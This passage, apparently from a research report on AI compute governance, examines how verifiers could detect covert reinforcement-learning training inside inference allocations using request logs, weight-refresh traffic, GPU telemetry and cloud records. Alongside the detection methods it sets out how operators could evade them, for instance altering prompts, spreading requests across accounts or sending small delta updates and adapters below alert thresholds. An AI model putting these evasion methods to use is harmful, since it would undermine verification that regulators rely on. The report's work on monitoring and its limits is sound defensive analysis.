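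| Traffic | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, hourly averages | 1,200–2,100 | 100–200 |
| Azure, coding, average | 2,556 | 23 |
| Hosting platform, average over a year | 5,847 | 412 |
| Coding agents, median per call to the model | About 120,000 | 214 |
| OpenThoughts questions, average | 246 | 11,600 |
| Alibaba's production training run | Up to 12,000 | Up to 46,000 |

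The ratio of tokens read to tokens generated can be a misleading sign of training because it depends on the task. Models on the hosting platform read about 14 tokens for every one they generated, while the model in the example with 8,192 rollouts generates 20 for every one it reads. But a reasoning model answering a customer's OpenThoughts questions generates 47 tokens for each one it reads. Gao and colleagues found that training on tasks with many turns, such as software repair, involves mostly reading, because the model keeps rereading a growing history.

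The spread of lengths doesn't distinguish training from serving either. Xiang and colleagues found that answer lengths in most ordinary workloads follow an exponential distribution, in which the 99th percentile is 6.6 times the median. The tail is longer still in BurstGPT, where answers average 125 tokens and the 99th percentile is 1,586, according to *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (2026). Synchronous training does differ from serving in that the whole batch has to wait for its longest rollouts, but asynchronous training removes this difference.

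Customers' prompts also repeat much of their text from one request to the next. Zhu and colleagues found that the coding agents took 95.7 per cent of their prompt tokens from the cache, slightly more than the 94 per cent in the training example. An agent resends its whole, growing history at every step, whereas a trainer sends the same complete prompt 16 times and gets 16 different answers. A verifier who knows only the cached share can't tell these patterns apart. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests took either almost none or almost all of their prompt from the cache, so even a very high share is normal for a single request.

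It is also not suspicious for one account to send most of the requests. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90 per cent of the requests to one of Alibaba's smaller models. On such a service, a customer running a trainer elsewhere could look like any other large business.

### Legitimate jobs that resemble rollouts

None of these traces labels evaluations or synthetic data jobs, so the comparisons below are based on what each job requires, not on measured traffic.

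Batch jobs, like reinforcement learning, can tolerate delays in individual requests. A company that uses a model to classify a million documents overnight can submit them all at once and let them queue. The requests may begin with the same long text, such as classification instructions. But each document normally appears once and needs one short answer, so full prompts that repeat with different answers still point to reinforcement learning.

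A service may also repeat a prompt, for example by generating 16 answers to a customer's question, scoring them and returning the best one. It still has to respond promptly, and its load varies with customer demand. It also sends out only one of the 16 answers, whereas a trainer outside the allocation needs the failed attempts too. A verifier who can measure how much generated text leaves the allocation could use this difference to distinguish serving from training, unless the customer has asked for all 16 answers.

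Evaluations resemble training even more closely. When testing their models, Zhou and colleagues generated 16 answers to each problem, twice as many as in training, with the same length limit. However, an evaluation reuses the same questions for every version it tests, while training works through a large collection. One of their training sets has about 17,000 problems, so at 32 prompts per step, a run takes about 530 steps to go through it once. A log of prompts over several days would therefore show a small set recurring in an evaluation and a long series of new prompts in training. An operator could obscure this difference by testing on thousands of questions, but would have to explain why the tests needed so many.

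Serving a fleet of coding agents resembles reinforcement learning on software tasks, because both involve long histories and many tool calls. People who use such agents leave gaps between requests. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses fell between an agent's final answer and the user's next message, when reading and typing often took longer than the cache kept its contents. Neither simulated tasks nor agents working unattended overnight have these gaps, though slow test environments delay simulated tasks. The remaining difference is that a trainer starts eight or 16 agents on the same task from the same state, though a company that tries several agents on each task and keeps the best result does this too.

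Synthetic data generation can produce the same kinds of requests and batches as rollouts. A developer has a model attempt each problem many times, keeps the correct attempts and trains another model on them. The prompts repeat, the answers are long and randomly sampled, a program scores them, and no user is waiting. The job doesn't need token probabilities or pauses between batches, but some reinforcement learning systems don't either. The only firm difference is that on-policy training keeps replacing the model, while synthetic data generation can use the same one until the job ends. This difference disappears if an operator trains in a single round from a fixed version, as in the μ-GRPO experiments. To tell the two apart, the verifier would then have to find out where the text was sent and what the recipient did with it.

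Requests can't reveal training on live use, because they come from genuine customers.

### What an observer has to see

Each feature requires a particular kind of record, and the more informative records tell a verifier more about customers.

| Record | What it can show | What it tells about customers |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings for each machine | Full batches, thinning tails and pauses in a synchronous run | Little beyond how busy the service is |
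| Times and token counts | Bursts, long answers, a common length limit, daily cycles | Working hours and volume of business, if the record separates accounts |
| Cached tokens and hashes of prompts | Repeated prompts, resumed rollouts | Which accounts send the same text |
| Request settings | Temperature, number of answers, returned probabilities | How customers have built their products |
| Full text | The tasks, the answers and often how a program could score them | Confidential documents, code and conversations |

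Many operators already keep the second kind of record. Nixon and colleagues published start and finish times, token counts, cached tokens and pseudonymous account numbers for every request, but no text. The Azure trace has only arrival times and lengths, which *Preble* (2024) notes are not enough to study how prompts overlap. *LLM-Pilot* (2024) describes a fuller log from an organisation's internal platform, with each user's identity, all request settings and the model's output. A verifier with such a log could check nearly every feature, but few commercial customers would accept the inspection.

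Token counts alone may be enough to find groups. Identical prompts have identical lengths, so 16 requests that arrive together with prompts of 1,137 tokens probably belong to one group. The lengths of the answers can also help. In the APRIL experiments with GRPO, the standard deviation of rollout length was 4,000 to 4,500 tokens across a batch but usually below 1,500 among rollouts of the same prompt. Customers who fill in a fixed form can also produce prompts of equal length, so a verifier would need to see many such groups before drawing a conclusion.

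Hashes allow a more exact comparison without giving the verifier the text. Identical prompts produce identical hashes, so the verifier only has to count matching hashes. However, a verifier who guesses a likely prompt can hash it and check whether a customer sent it. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash, but the verifier then needs to confirm that the operator used the same key throughout.

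Pseudonyms give limited protection. Xiang and colleagues found that large customers' request lengths and timing follow stable patterns, and that one customer sent only images of a single size. Someone who knows a customer's product might recognise the customer from such a pattern.

An operator who wants to hide rollouts can easily alter most of these features. Adding a different line to the start of each prompt changes its hash and length. It also stops the rollouts from sharing a cache, so in the example the workers process 2.05 million prompt tokens per step instead of 128,000. This increase is small next to the 41 million generated tokens, though it would be larger for agent tasks with long openings. Adding the line at the end instead preserves the shared cache, but the count of cached tokens then still reveals the common opening. The operator can also spread each group over several minutes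 and accounts.

A classifier could combine many weak features, and it might run inside the operator's cluster so that only its results leave. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose. They trained a small language model to sort 100,000 requests by topic, ran it on their internal servers and kept no link between the results and individual users. None of the studies described above, including theirs, tested a classifier that separates rollouts from evaluations, synthetic data or customers' requests, so they provide no error rates for a verifier to rely on. A useful test would need labelled logs from all of these jobs, including asynchronous training runs and runs that operators had tried to disguise.

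## Measuring weight loads without reading their content

An on-policy run can't continue without new weights, so an operator can disguise requests more easily than it can avoid sending new weights. A verifier can look for these weights without reading them by measuring how much data moves, when it moves and how the GPUs behave meanwhile. New weights travel to a rollout worker over a link between machines, then usually cross another link from the host (the ordinary computer that controls the GPUs) to the GPU, where they replace the old weights in memory. The GPU's power draw may also change while it waits for them.

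None of the monitoring experiments described below included a weight refresh. The table entries are therefore inferred from sizes and times that developers of training systems have published. They assume a model with a trillion weights at one byte each and a delta update a hundred times smaller.

| Measuring point | Ordinary model load | Full refresh | Delta update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between machines | 1,000 GB once, or nothing if the machine has its own copy | 1,000 GB every time | About 10 GB every time |
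| Link from host to GPU | 1,000 GB, divided among the replica's chips | Usually the same, every time | 10 GB if the GPU applies the changes, 1,000 GB if the host does |
| GPU memory | Memory in use rises from almost nothing to a steady level | The level stays the same but the contents change | The level stays the same and about 1 per cent of the values change |
| Power | Low for tens of seconds or longer | A dip of up to about ten seconds, perhaps followed by a peak | Perhaps no visible dip |

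### Links between machines

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether traffic between machines is enough to distinguish training from inference. They rented two machines, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each machine recorded the network counters every 15 seconds. They trained two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, and ran models that generated text, images and video.

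| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training with an exchange only every 500 steps | Spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

The gap arises because the training machines exchange weights and gradients at every step, while during inference the link carries little more than requests and answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Where there is no hard limit, they suggest an alert when more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s. They consider this more reliable than an alert on the momentary rate, which is noisy and depends on when the monitor samples it.

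Loading a model broke the limit even when the machines only served it afterwards. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which would need 39 hours at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose three remedies:

- The verifier looks at the total traffic over a longer period.
- The rules allow infrequent bursts above the limit.
- Weights go first to a server that the verifier trusts, which checks that they are permitted and passes them on.

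A verifier that sets an allowance for total traffic would also have to limit the number of bursts, because delta updates are small. If an operator may load the trillion-weight model once a day, the same 1,000 GB is enough for 100 delta updates, or one about every 14 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that a model load runs in only one direction, unlike the exchange of gradients. Weight refreshes are one-way too, so a rule that excused every one-way transfer would also excuse them. The trusted server avoids both problems because it handles each new version, however small the update.

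Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their mechanism may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, and leave the analysis to later work. The sizes of the transfers partly show whether it would. The table compares the 1 MB/s limit with a stricter one from Scher and Thiergart, who suggest 1 megabit per second (125 kB/s) in each direction for a group of 128 chips.

| Transfer | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 125 kB/s |
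|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 93 days |
| Delta update, 10 GB | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |
| Adapter, 160 MB | 2.7 minutes | 21 minutes |

Either limit would rule out a refresh every few minutes for a trillion-weight model, even with delta updates. Adapters are much harder to stop. A 160 MB adapter sent every five minutes adds up to 1.9 GB an hour, which wouldn't trigger the 2 GB alert. A lower threshold would help on a quiet text service, since 10 kB/s is only 36 MB an hour, but large machines need a higher one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would exchange about 1.4 MB/s of text at full speed, or 5 GB an hour. This ordinary traffic would trigger the alert and could easily contain an adapter.

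Scher and Thiergart derived their limit from the training of Llama 3.1 405B:

1. Each group of 128 chips would have to send and receive gradients at 131 GB/s.
2. Inference would need at most 85 kB/s for its tokens.
3. Known methods of reducing communication might cut the training figure 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s.
4. A limit of 125 kB/s would still make such a run about 100 times slower, while leaving room for the tokens.

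At that speed, loading the model would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the link fully at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. A rollout worker could then also receive a full copy every two days. At the lag of 256 steps that M2PO tolerated, a run could wait 48 hours between refreshes if each step took at least 11.25 minutes, which is within Composer 2's range of five to fifteen minutes. These openings would therefore slow many runs but not necessarily stop them, provided that much larger models tolerate the same lag. More generally, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits wouldn't prevent training in which most of the computation goes into generating data.

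The verifier has to measure traffic at the boundary of the whole replica. Each model in the experiment fitted on one or two GPUs, but a large replica can span several machines that exchange data constantly as they serve a request, and including that internal traffic would hide the incoming weights. The verifier also has to keep the 15-second samples to find the refresh interval. Sarbakysh and Moskvin plotted five-minute averages, in which a refresh every five minutes would look like a constant flow.

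Their monitor runs on machines the operator controls, and they call this version "trivially spoofable". The operator has to vouch that the program covers every link between the machines and that nobody has altered the readings. The prototype covers only the main Ethernet port and the links inside each machine, so a complete system would also have to cover any other network ports and the management network.

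Network links are probably the easiest of the four measuring points to take out of the operator's control, because a cable leaves the machine and the verifier can attach its own equipment. Scher and Thiergart propose network hardware with a visible switch between slow and fast modes, which cameras and inspectors can check. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a prototype by the engineering company Amodo that limits bandwidth on separate network processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) goes further and describes taps that commit the operator to the content of all traffic, but a limiter only needs to count bytes.

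### The link from host to GPU

When a machine reloads a model from its own drive, the weights don't cross the network, but they still cross the link from the host to the GPU. Monitoring that link therefore detects loads that a network monitor misses. Comparing the two measurements could help a verifier distinguish repeated loads of stored weights from possible new versions. A machine that swaps between ten stored models has heavy traffic on its host link and little on its network link, while a rollout worker has traffic on both because each new version comes from outside the machine.

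The loads are short. Suppose 16 GPUs share the trillion-weight model and each holds 62.5 GB. The host links in the Sarbakysh and Moskvin test machines carry about 32 GB/s, so loading that share takes about two seconds. A GPU's share of a delta update is 625 MB, which takes about 0.02 seconds. A monitor that reads the current speed once a second would probably miss most of these updates, but one that adds up all the bytes would count them.

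The transfer sizes also depend on where the machine applies a delta update. If the host updates its own copy of the weights and then reloads the whole model, 10 GB arrives over the network and 1,000 GB crosses to the GPUs. This mismatch would be a fairly specific sign of delta updates, because an ordinary restart has no small network transfer just before it.

Other traffic can obscure the pattern. In the test machines, the GPUs also used these links to communicate with each other, so the counters recorded weights together with the intermediate results of ordinary inference. Many larger machines have separate, faster links between GPUs, which reduces other traffic on the host link. But weights sent from one GPU to another, as in LlamaRL, may then bypass the host link too.

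### GPU memory

Memory use is a poor guide to weight refreshes. It rises when a model first loads, then stays level even when new weights of the same size overwrite the old ones. It might rise briefly if a worker receives the new version before discarding the old one, unless the worker keeps the incoming weights in the host's memory.

A monitor that detects changes in the stored values would be much more useful. Scher and Thiergart list "modification of weights in memory" among possible ways to distinguish training from other work. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to need less than three years of development, but say it is unclear how to build it or how reliable it would be. Their reasoning is about training, which changes the weights repeatedly, but it applies equally to a rollout worker, whose weights change at every refresh.

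They also describe a more concrete mechanism, on-chip weight logging, which they expect to take one to five years. From time to time, the chip saves a snapshot of its memory or computes a hash of the weights it holds, and ideally signs the result so that the verifier can check where it came from. Scher and Thiergart intend the logs for checking declared training runs, but a verifier could use the hashes to look for changes:

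1. The chip hashes its weights at a time the operator can't predict.
2. It signs the hash and sends it to the verifier.
3. The verifier compares the hash with earlier ones from the same chip.

With one hash an hour, a fixed model produces the same hash 24 times a day, while a model that changes every five minutes produces 24 different ones. The verifier can see that the weights keep changing without catching all 288 of the day's versions. Chips that rotate among ten stored models produce at most ten different hashes, which keep recurring.

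The difficulty is deciding which part of the memory to hash. The KV cache shares memory with the weights and changes with every token, so a hash of all the memory would change even when the weights didn't. The chip therefore needs a reliable record of where the weights are, including any adapters and any second model. If the operator supplies that record, the verifier has to check that it is complete.

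Hashing each block of weights separately wouldn't reveal much about the size of a change. Hu and colleagues found that a typical refresh changed about 95% of blocks, so a delta update and a switch to an unrelated model would both change nearly every block. Counting the individual values that differ would distinguish the two, but the monitor would need access to both versions of the weights.

### Power and the GPU's own readings

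Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses measurements Nvidia GPUs already provide. It takes nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host. The readings contain no text or weights, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

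Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier combines 400 decision trees and usually classifies 30 seconds of readings at a time. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. For kinds of disguised training absent from the data used to build it, accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent, but it fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader knew how the classifier worked.

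The false alarm rate was 3.1 per cent. A service that runs all day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so about 90 of them would wrongly count as training each day. The verifier would have to look for sustained results, but the errors might cluster in particular kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari did not test services with many simultaneous users, which many inference allocations mainly run.

The proposed explanation for the classifier's success is that training needs about three times as much energy as running the model, because the backward pass triples the computation for each token. Someone trying to evade detection can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it without skipping the gradient computation.

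A rollout worker runs no backward pass, so it uses about as much energy per token as a machine serving customers with the same model and batch sizes. A perfect version of this classifier would label the worker as inference, which is correct for that chip. But a verifier would be wrong to conclude from the label that the allocation wasn't supporting a training run.

The data don't show how well the classifier detects reinforcement learning. The 867 training runs include 180 of ordinary supervised training, 72 and 152 of two methods for dividing training among GPUs, 42 of LoRA fine-tuning and 421 of disguised training. Neither these categories nor the appendix's list of disguises includes a workload identified as reinforcement learning. One group of disguised runs updates a model alongside inference, but it computes the gradients on the monitored chips. The classifier may therefore detect reinforcement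 learning that alternates between generation and training on the same GPUs, but the results give no reason to expect it to detect separate rollout workers.

It could also flag reinforcement learning for the wrong reason. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations without training and found that 35 per cent had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. Some of these were language models reading long prompts. Rollout workers do a lot of this in agent tasks, but customers' coding agents do it too, so such an alarm wouldn't identify reinforcement learning.

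Someone could train a new classifier on the same readings to look for refreshes. In RollArt, rollout workers waited 9.6 seconds for new weights and then reprocessed the text of unfinished rollouts. Reading text generally draws more power than generating it, according to Scher and Thiergart, so the power reading would probably dip for about ten seconds and then peak. The fastest refreshes in the WeightBridge tests left chips idle for only 0.14 seconds, which would be hard to see with one reading a second. The classifier would also need longer periods of readings than the two minutes or less that Rahman and Tajdari tested. One step of Composer 2 takes longer than two minutes, so periods that short would rarely contain two refreshes.

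If many workers load new weights at the same time, the dip in their power draw might be visible in the building's power supply. If a thousand GPUs each drew 300 watts less for ten seconds, demand would fall by 0.3 megawatts during that time. In a system like Laminar, where workers load weights at different times, total demand would hardly change.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make such measurements more reliable. Inspectors get temporary access to the code and record the power and network readings while the operator runs approved work. If later readings don't match these records, there is another inspection. For an inference allocation, the inspectors could record a fixed model under light and heavy demand. Regular dips or bursts of incoming data would then stand out against that site's normal pattern. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take less than two years to develop.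 However, it is unclear how much the readings vary within one kind of work, and each major change to the service would require new access.

The classifier's results also assume that the readings are genuine. An operator with full control of a machine could replace them, so Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the hardware has to provide:

- The monitor reads the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with.
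- The hardware signs the readings, with safeguards against replaying old ones.
- The machine starts only an approved version of the monitoring software.

An external power meter can confirm that a GPU's reported power is plausible, but it can't check the memory or traffic readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, the plug reading rose by 0.97 watts for each one-watt rise in the GPU's reading. The plug also measured power used by the host's processor, which the GPU's reading excludes.

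### Probes for a machine nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) assumes that both the host and the GPU may be under hostile control. It notes that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that researchers have broken several of the protected processing modes meant to prevent this. The paper instead proposes giving the GPU a task and timing the answer.

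One of their tests checks whether a known block of data is still in the GPU's memory:

1. The verifier fills part of the memory with random data, 60 GB in the main experiment.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number.
3. The GPU has to combine that number with data from many places in the block and return a hash.
4. The verifier checks the hash and the time taken.

If the block has moved to the host's memory, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower link. On an Nvidia H100, the fetch added more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to distinguish even over a network. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 48 GB model alongside the 60 GB block on a GPU with 96 GB, some of the block no longer fitted and the answers slowed down.

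Their other tests measure how busy the chip is. A matrix calculation took 2.3 seconds on an otherwise idle H100, 3.0 seconds when a small language model was also running, and 4.7 seconds with a 72-billion-weight model instead. But a larger model doesn't always cause a longer delay. In a test on an older GPU, a 9 GB model caused a longer delay than a 12 GB one, probably because the two used different parts of the chip.

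These probes would reveal little about weight refreshes. Replacing one version of the weights with another of the same size leaves the memory as full as before, so the 60 GB test would give the same result. A probe might slow down if it coincided with a load, but the experiment's probes came only about once a minute on average. If a two-second load occurred every five minutes, fewer than one probe in a hundred would fall within it. A burst of customers' requests could also cause a similar delay.

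Monfared and colleagues tested the probes only alongside inference, set no formal alarm thresholds and did not measure error rates. The timing tasks use extra power and slow down the model continuously, while the memory test hardly affects speed but takes up 60 GB that the operator could otherwise use for weights or caches. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies less on the chip's own behaviour. It combines physical monitoring with repeated computation on several independent systems and memory wiping.

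## Weighing the signs in a worked case

The instruments can show that weights are reaching an allocation, but the verifier still has to work out why. It makes sense to start with the cheapest and least intrusive checks, because most allocations will drop out before anyone has to look at customers' requests:

1. Obtain the operator's declaration: which models run on the chips, how often they change, how many replicas run by day and by night, and who uses them.
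2. Measure how often weights load and how much data each load moves.
3. Where the records allow it, separate new versions from reloads of old ones.
4. Compare the requests with the declared use.
5. Ask the operator to explain whatever doesn't fit.
6. If the explanation fails, or nobody can check it, escalate through steps that both sides agreed in advance.

In this invented case, an operator holds an inference allocation with 20 replicas of a trillion-weight model. Each replica occupies 16 chips, a full copy of the weights is 1,000 GB and a delta update is 10 GB. The operator declares that it serves one released model to software companies, replaces it about once a month and shuts down 12 replicas every night.

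### Why the declaration comes first

Abnormal behaviour is hard to recognise without a definition of normal behaviour. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, argues that an agreement can provide one by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload counts as an anomaly. In the invented case, a new version of the model in the second week would be an anomaly even if it had nothing to do with training.

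*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a rule that would make new versions easier to question by requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. An operator who loads 144 new versions a day would have to declare the run that produced them or leave them without a declared origin.

The declaration should also cover the operator's ordinary habits. For limits on network traffic, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the verifier offer a default and negotiate a different limit with any operator who can show unusual needs. The operator in the invented case could use such a negotiation to record its nightly shutdown, so that 12 loads every morning don't raise an alarm. The verifier should resist vague entries such as "updates as required", which would cover a training run as well as a monthly release.

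### Three explanations for the same traffic

Suppose the meters on most replicas' network ports record between 1 and 1.5 TB of incoming weights a day. The table compares three explanations, on the assumption that machines inside the allocation pass new weights to one another, so each new version crosses the border only once.

| | Scaling with demand | Product updated daily | Reinforcement learning, refresh every 10 minutes |
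|---|---|---|---|
| Loads per day, all replicas | 12 | 20 | 2,880 |
| Data per load | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 10 GB |
| Data per replica per day | 1 TB for 12 replicas, none for 8 | 1 TB | 1.44 TB |
| New weights crossing the border per day | None | 1 TB | 1.44 TB |
| New versions per day | 0 | 1 | 144 |

The daily volume hardly helps distinguish between the explanations, because 144 delta updates add up to about as much data as one or two full copies. The difference between 1 and 1.44 TB is too small to rely on, since published figures for a single update of a model this size range from a few gigabytes to about 50 GB. If the run sent full copies instead, each replica would receive 144 TB a day, and that volume alone would rule out the other two explanations.

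The number of loads distinguishes the training run from the other two explanations here, but it wouldn't distinguish the run from a host that swaps several models on the same chips. Load size and interval together are more specific. A 10 GB load every ten minutes doesn't fit a restart or a release, though it could be a series of customers' adapters. The number of new versions distinguishes all three explanations but is the hardest to measure, because a byte counter doesn't differentiate new versions from old ones.

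Suppose the same run refreshes once a day. If the trainer takes a step every ten minutes, it takes 144 steps between refreshes, which is within the lag of 256 steps that M2PO tolerated in much smaller models. The allocation then makes 20 loads a day and receives one new version, the same as the product updated daily. If the operator also sends a full copy each time, the sizes match too, and none of the measurements in the table can distinguish the two cases.

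The timing and size of requests might help distinguish reinforcement learning from other causes of frequent weight updates. Suppose a log of times and token counts shows that 40 per cent of requests arrive between midnight and six in groups of 16, with equal prompt lengths within each group. Neither scaling nor a daily update explains this, so the operator has to name another cause, such as nightly evaluations or a customer who pays for 16 answers to each question. If the log shows no groups, the verifier has learned less, because an operator can easily disguise them.

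Comparing chip activity with inspectors' recordings of permitted work probably wouldn't settle the matter. Scher and Thiergart expect a model's chip activity to look very similar whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, which suggests that rollouts would also look much like answers to customers. A mismatch might only reflect the number of chips allocated, since it is unclear whether a model's activity looks the same on 16 chips as on 128.

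### How many alarms are false

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 inference allocations, and 20 of them run reinforcement learning. The update test, which is based on the timing and novelty of weight loads, correctly flags 90 per cent of these 20 and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented too.

- Correct alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 980 × 0.03 = 29.4, or about 29

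Only 38 per cent of the alarms are correct, even though the test is right about 97 per cent of all allocations. Lawful allocations are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the training runs do. The proportion depends heavily on how common the training runs are, which the verifier doesn't know:

| Allocations running reinforcement learning, out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
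|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 30 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| 200 | 180 | 24 | 88% |

Catching more of the runs would barely improve this. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built to recognise training on a chip found 98.90 per cent of training in runs it had not seen before and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. With those rates, the example would have 20 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so 40 per cent would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.3 per cent while still catching 90 per cent would raise the share to 86 per cent. (That classifier isn't designed to detect rollout workers, so its rates only show that 3 per cent is a realistic order of magnitude.)

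The verifier can choose a stricter or looser threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which would rather not flag legitimate customers.

### When a second sign adds little

The verifier could add a request test that looks for groups of identical prompts with different answers. Suppose this test catches 80 per cent of the training runs and flags 10 per cent of the other allocations, and that the verifier acts only when both tests raise an alarm.

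If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the request test also wrongly flags about three of the 29 allocations that the update test wrongly flagged, or 10 per cent. But the 29 are not a random selection, and many may be evaluating models under development, which also involves loading new versions and repeating prompts. Suppose the request test wrongly flags 60 per cent of the 29, although its error rate across all lawful allocations is still 10 per cent.

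| Rule | Training runs flagged, of 20 | Other allocations flagged, of 980 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update test alone | 18 | 29.4 | 38% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 14.4 | 2.9 | 83% |
| Both tests, correlated errors | 14.4 | 17.6 | 45% |

The value of the request test depends on how it performs among allocations that the update test has already flagged. If the tests' errors are independent, a training run in that group is eight times as likely as a lawful allocation to fail the request test (80 ÷ 10), so a failure multiplies the odds of reinforcement learning by eight. If the errors are correlated, the factor is only 1.33 (80 ÷ 60). A verifier who multiplied by eight in the correlated case would claim 83 per cent confidence when the correct figure was 45 per cent. In both cases, requiring both tests to raise an alarm also increases missed runs from two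 to between five and six.

A second sign is therefore useful if the likely innocent explanations don't also produce it. A dip in power and a burst of network traffic may both come from the same weight load, so seeing both adds little evidence about why the weights were loaded. The amount of generated text leaving the allocation may be more useful, since an evaluation can keep the answers on site and send out only the scores.

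Repeating a test on the same allocation can have the same weakness. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one GPU and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work. When fitted to about four minutes of text generation, the detector wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run and 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Errors like these occur together, so 30 alarms on one bad day may be only one piece of evidence.

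### What cloud providers could contribute

Many inference allocations will belong to cloud providers, who already keep some of the necessary records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose using these records against developers who split or disguise a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. Providers know which hardware a customer ordered and for how long, how much data moves between machines and in and out of the cluster, and how much energy the work uses. The proposed classification works as follows:

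1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the workload is for. If the customer declares training, the classification ends there.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines.
3. If all three reach their thresholds, the workload counts as training.
4. If only one or two do, it counts as "potentially training" and may face an inspection.
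5. If none does, it counts as non-training.

Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations as the threshold for the middle class. The hypothetical allocation could reach it in about 36 days if each of its 320 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would do so whether it served customers or generated rollouts, so the classification helps select large allocations for inspection but doesn't distinguish between the three explanations.

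A further procedure is more relevant because it adds together a customer's suspicious workloads if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. Seferis and Fist would set that amount by multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For 1,000 updates of the trillion-weight model and a thousandfold reduction, the threshold is 1,000 GB. A rollout allocation receiving 10 GB every ten minutes would reach it in under 17 hours, and the provider would then count the allocation and its trainer as one run. If each update were a 160 MB adapter instead, reaching the threshold would take 43 days. The procedure does not link the two workloads if the trainer belongs to another customer or is in a building whose owner doesn't report to anyone.

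Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add activity, because a run can't reduce the computation and bandwidth it needs. That is reasonable for conventional pre-training, but in reinforcement learning an operator can cut the incoming weight traffic a hundredfold with delta updates, and further by waiting longer between updates. They also expect split training runs to exchange data at regular intervals, in a recognisable pattern. A rollout worker's traffic may be just as regular, though an operator can vary the intervals. They acknowledge that their approach fails if the parts of a run exchange almost no data, and training in rounds from a fixed version of the model comes close to that.

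They prefer false alarms to missed runs because they think only a handful of companies can train frontier models and a needless inspection costs little. Inference allocations will probably outnumber those companies. In the example of 1,000 allocations, a weekly test that raises 29 false alarms each time would lead to about 1,500 needless inspections a year. They reason from scenarios rather than trials with real workloads, so they give no error rates to replace the invented ones.

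### From an anomaly to a cause

In the invented case, the verifier now has a list of new versions and a log of grouped requests, neither of which matches the declaration. These mismatches don't establish a violation. Kimpson's detector gave similar scores to hidden training, open training and unrelated computing, and it flagged a run that computed updates but discarded them all. Kimpson compares the detector's alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent cause.

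Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. A failed check may result from evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a fault in the checking software. Treating every fault as a breach will soon destroy the agreement through false alarms, but the threat of detection won't deter operators who can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction.

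The second danger is that operators who can explain away detections are harder to deter. Cankaya assumes that operators want to cheat without getting caught, and that they hold back when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the verifier detects 90 per cent of runs, the loss has to be at least 1.1 times the gain. If operators can explain away half of those detections, the effective probability falls to 45 per cent and the loss has to be at least 2.2 times the gain.

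Cankaya proposes using testing to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on increasing levels of disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The testing would have to be extensive. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, almost all of it idle time. At that rate, monitors on the 320 chips of the invented allocation would raise about 36 alarms an hour.

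Two possible findings are also too few for weight updates, because some causes are neither technical errors nor necessarily malicious. An operator may have started live training on customers' use without amending the declaration, or a customer may be sending its own policy to be run. The agreement needs a way to correct the declaration and decide whether the use is lawful.

Cankaya leaves the content of an investigation open. For the invented case, it might run like this:

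1. The operator has three days to say where the new versions came from and which customers sent the grouped requests.
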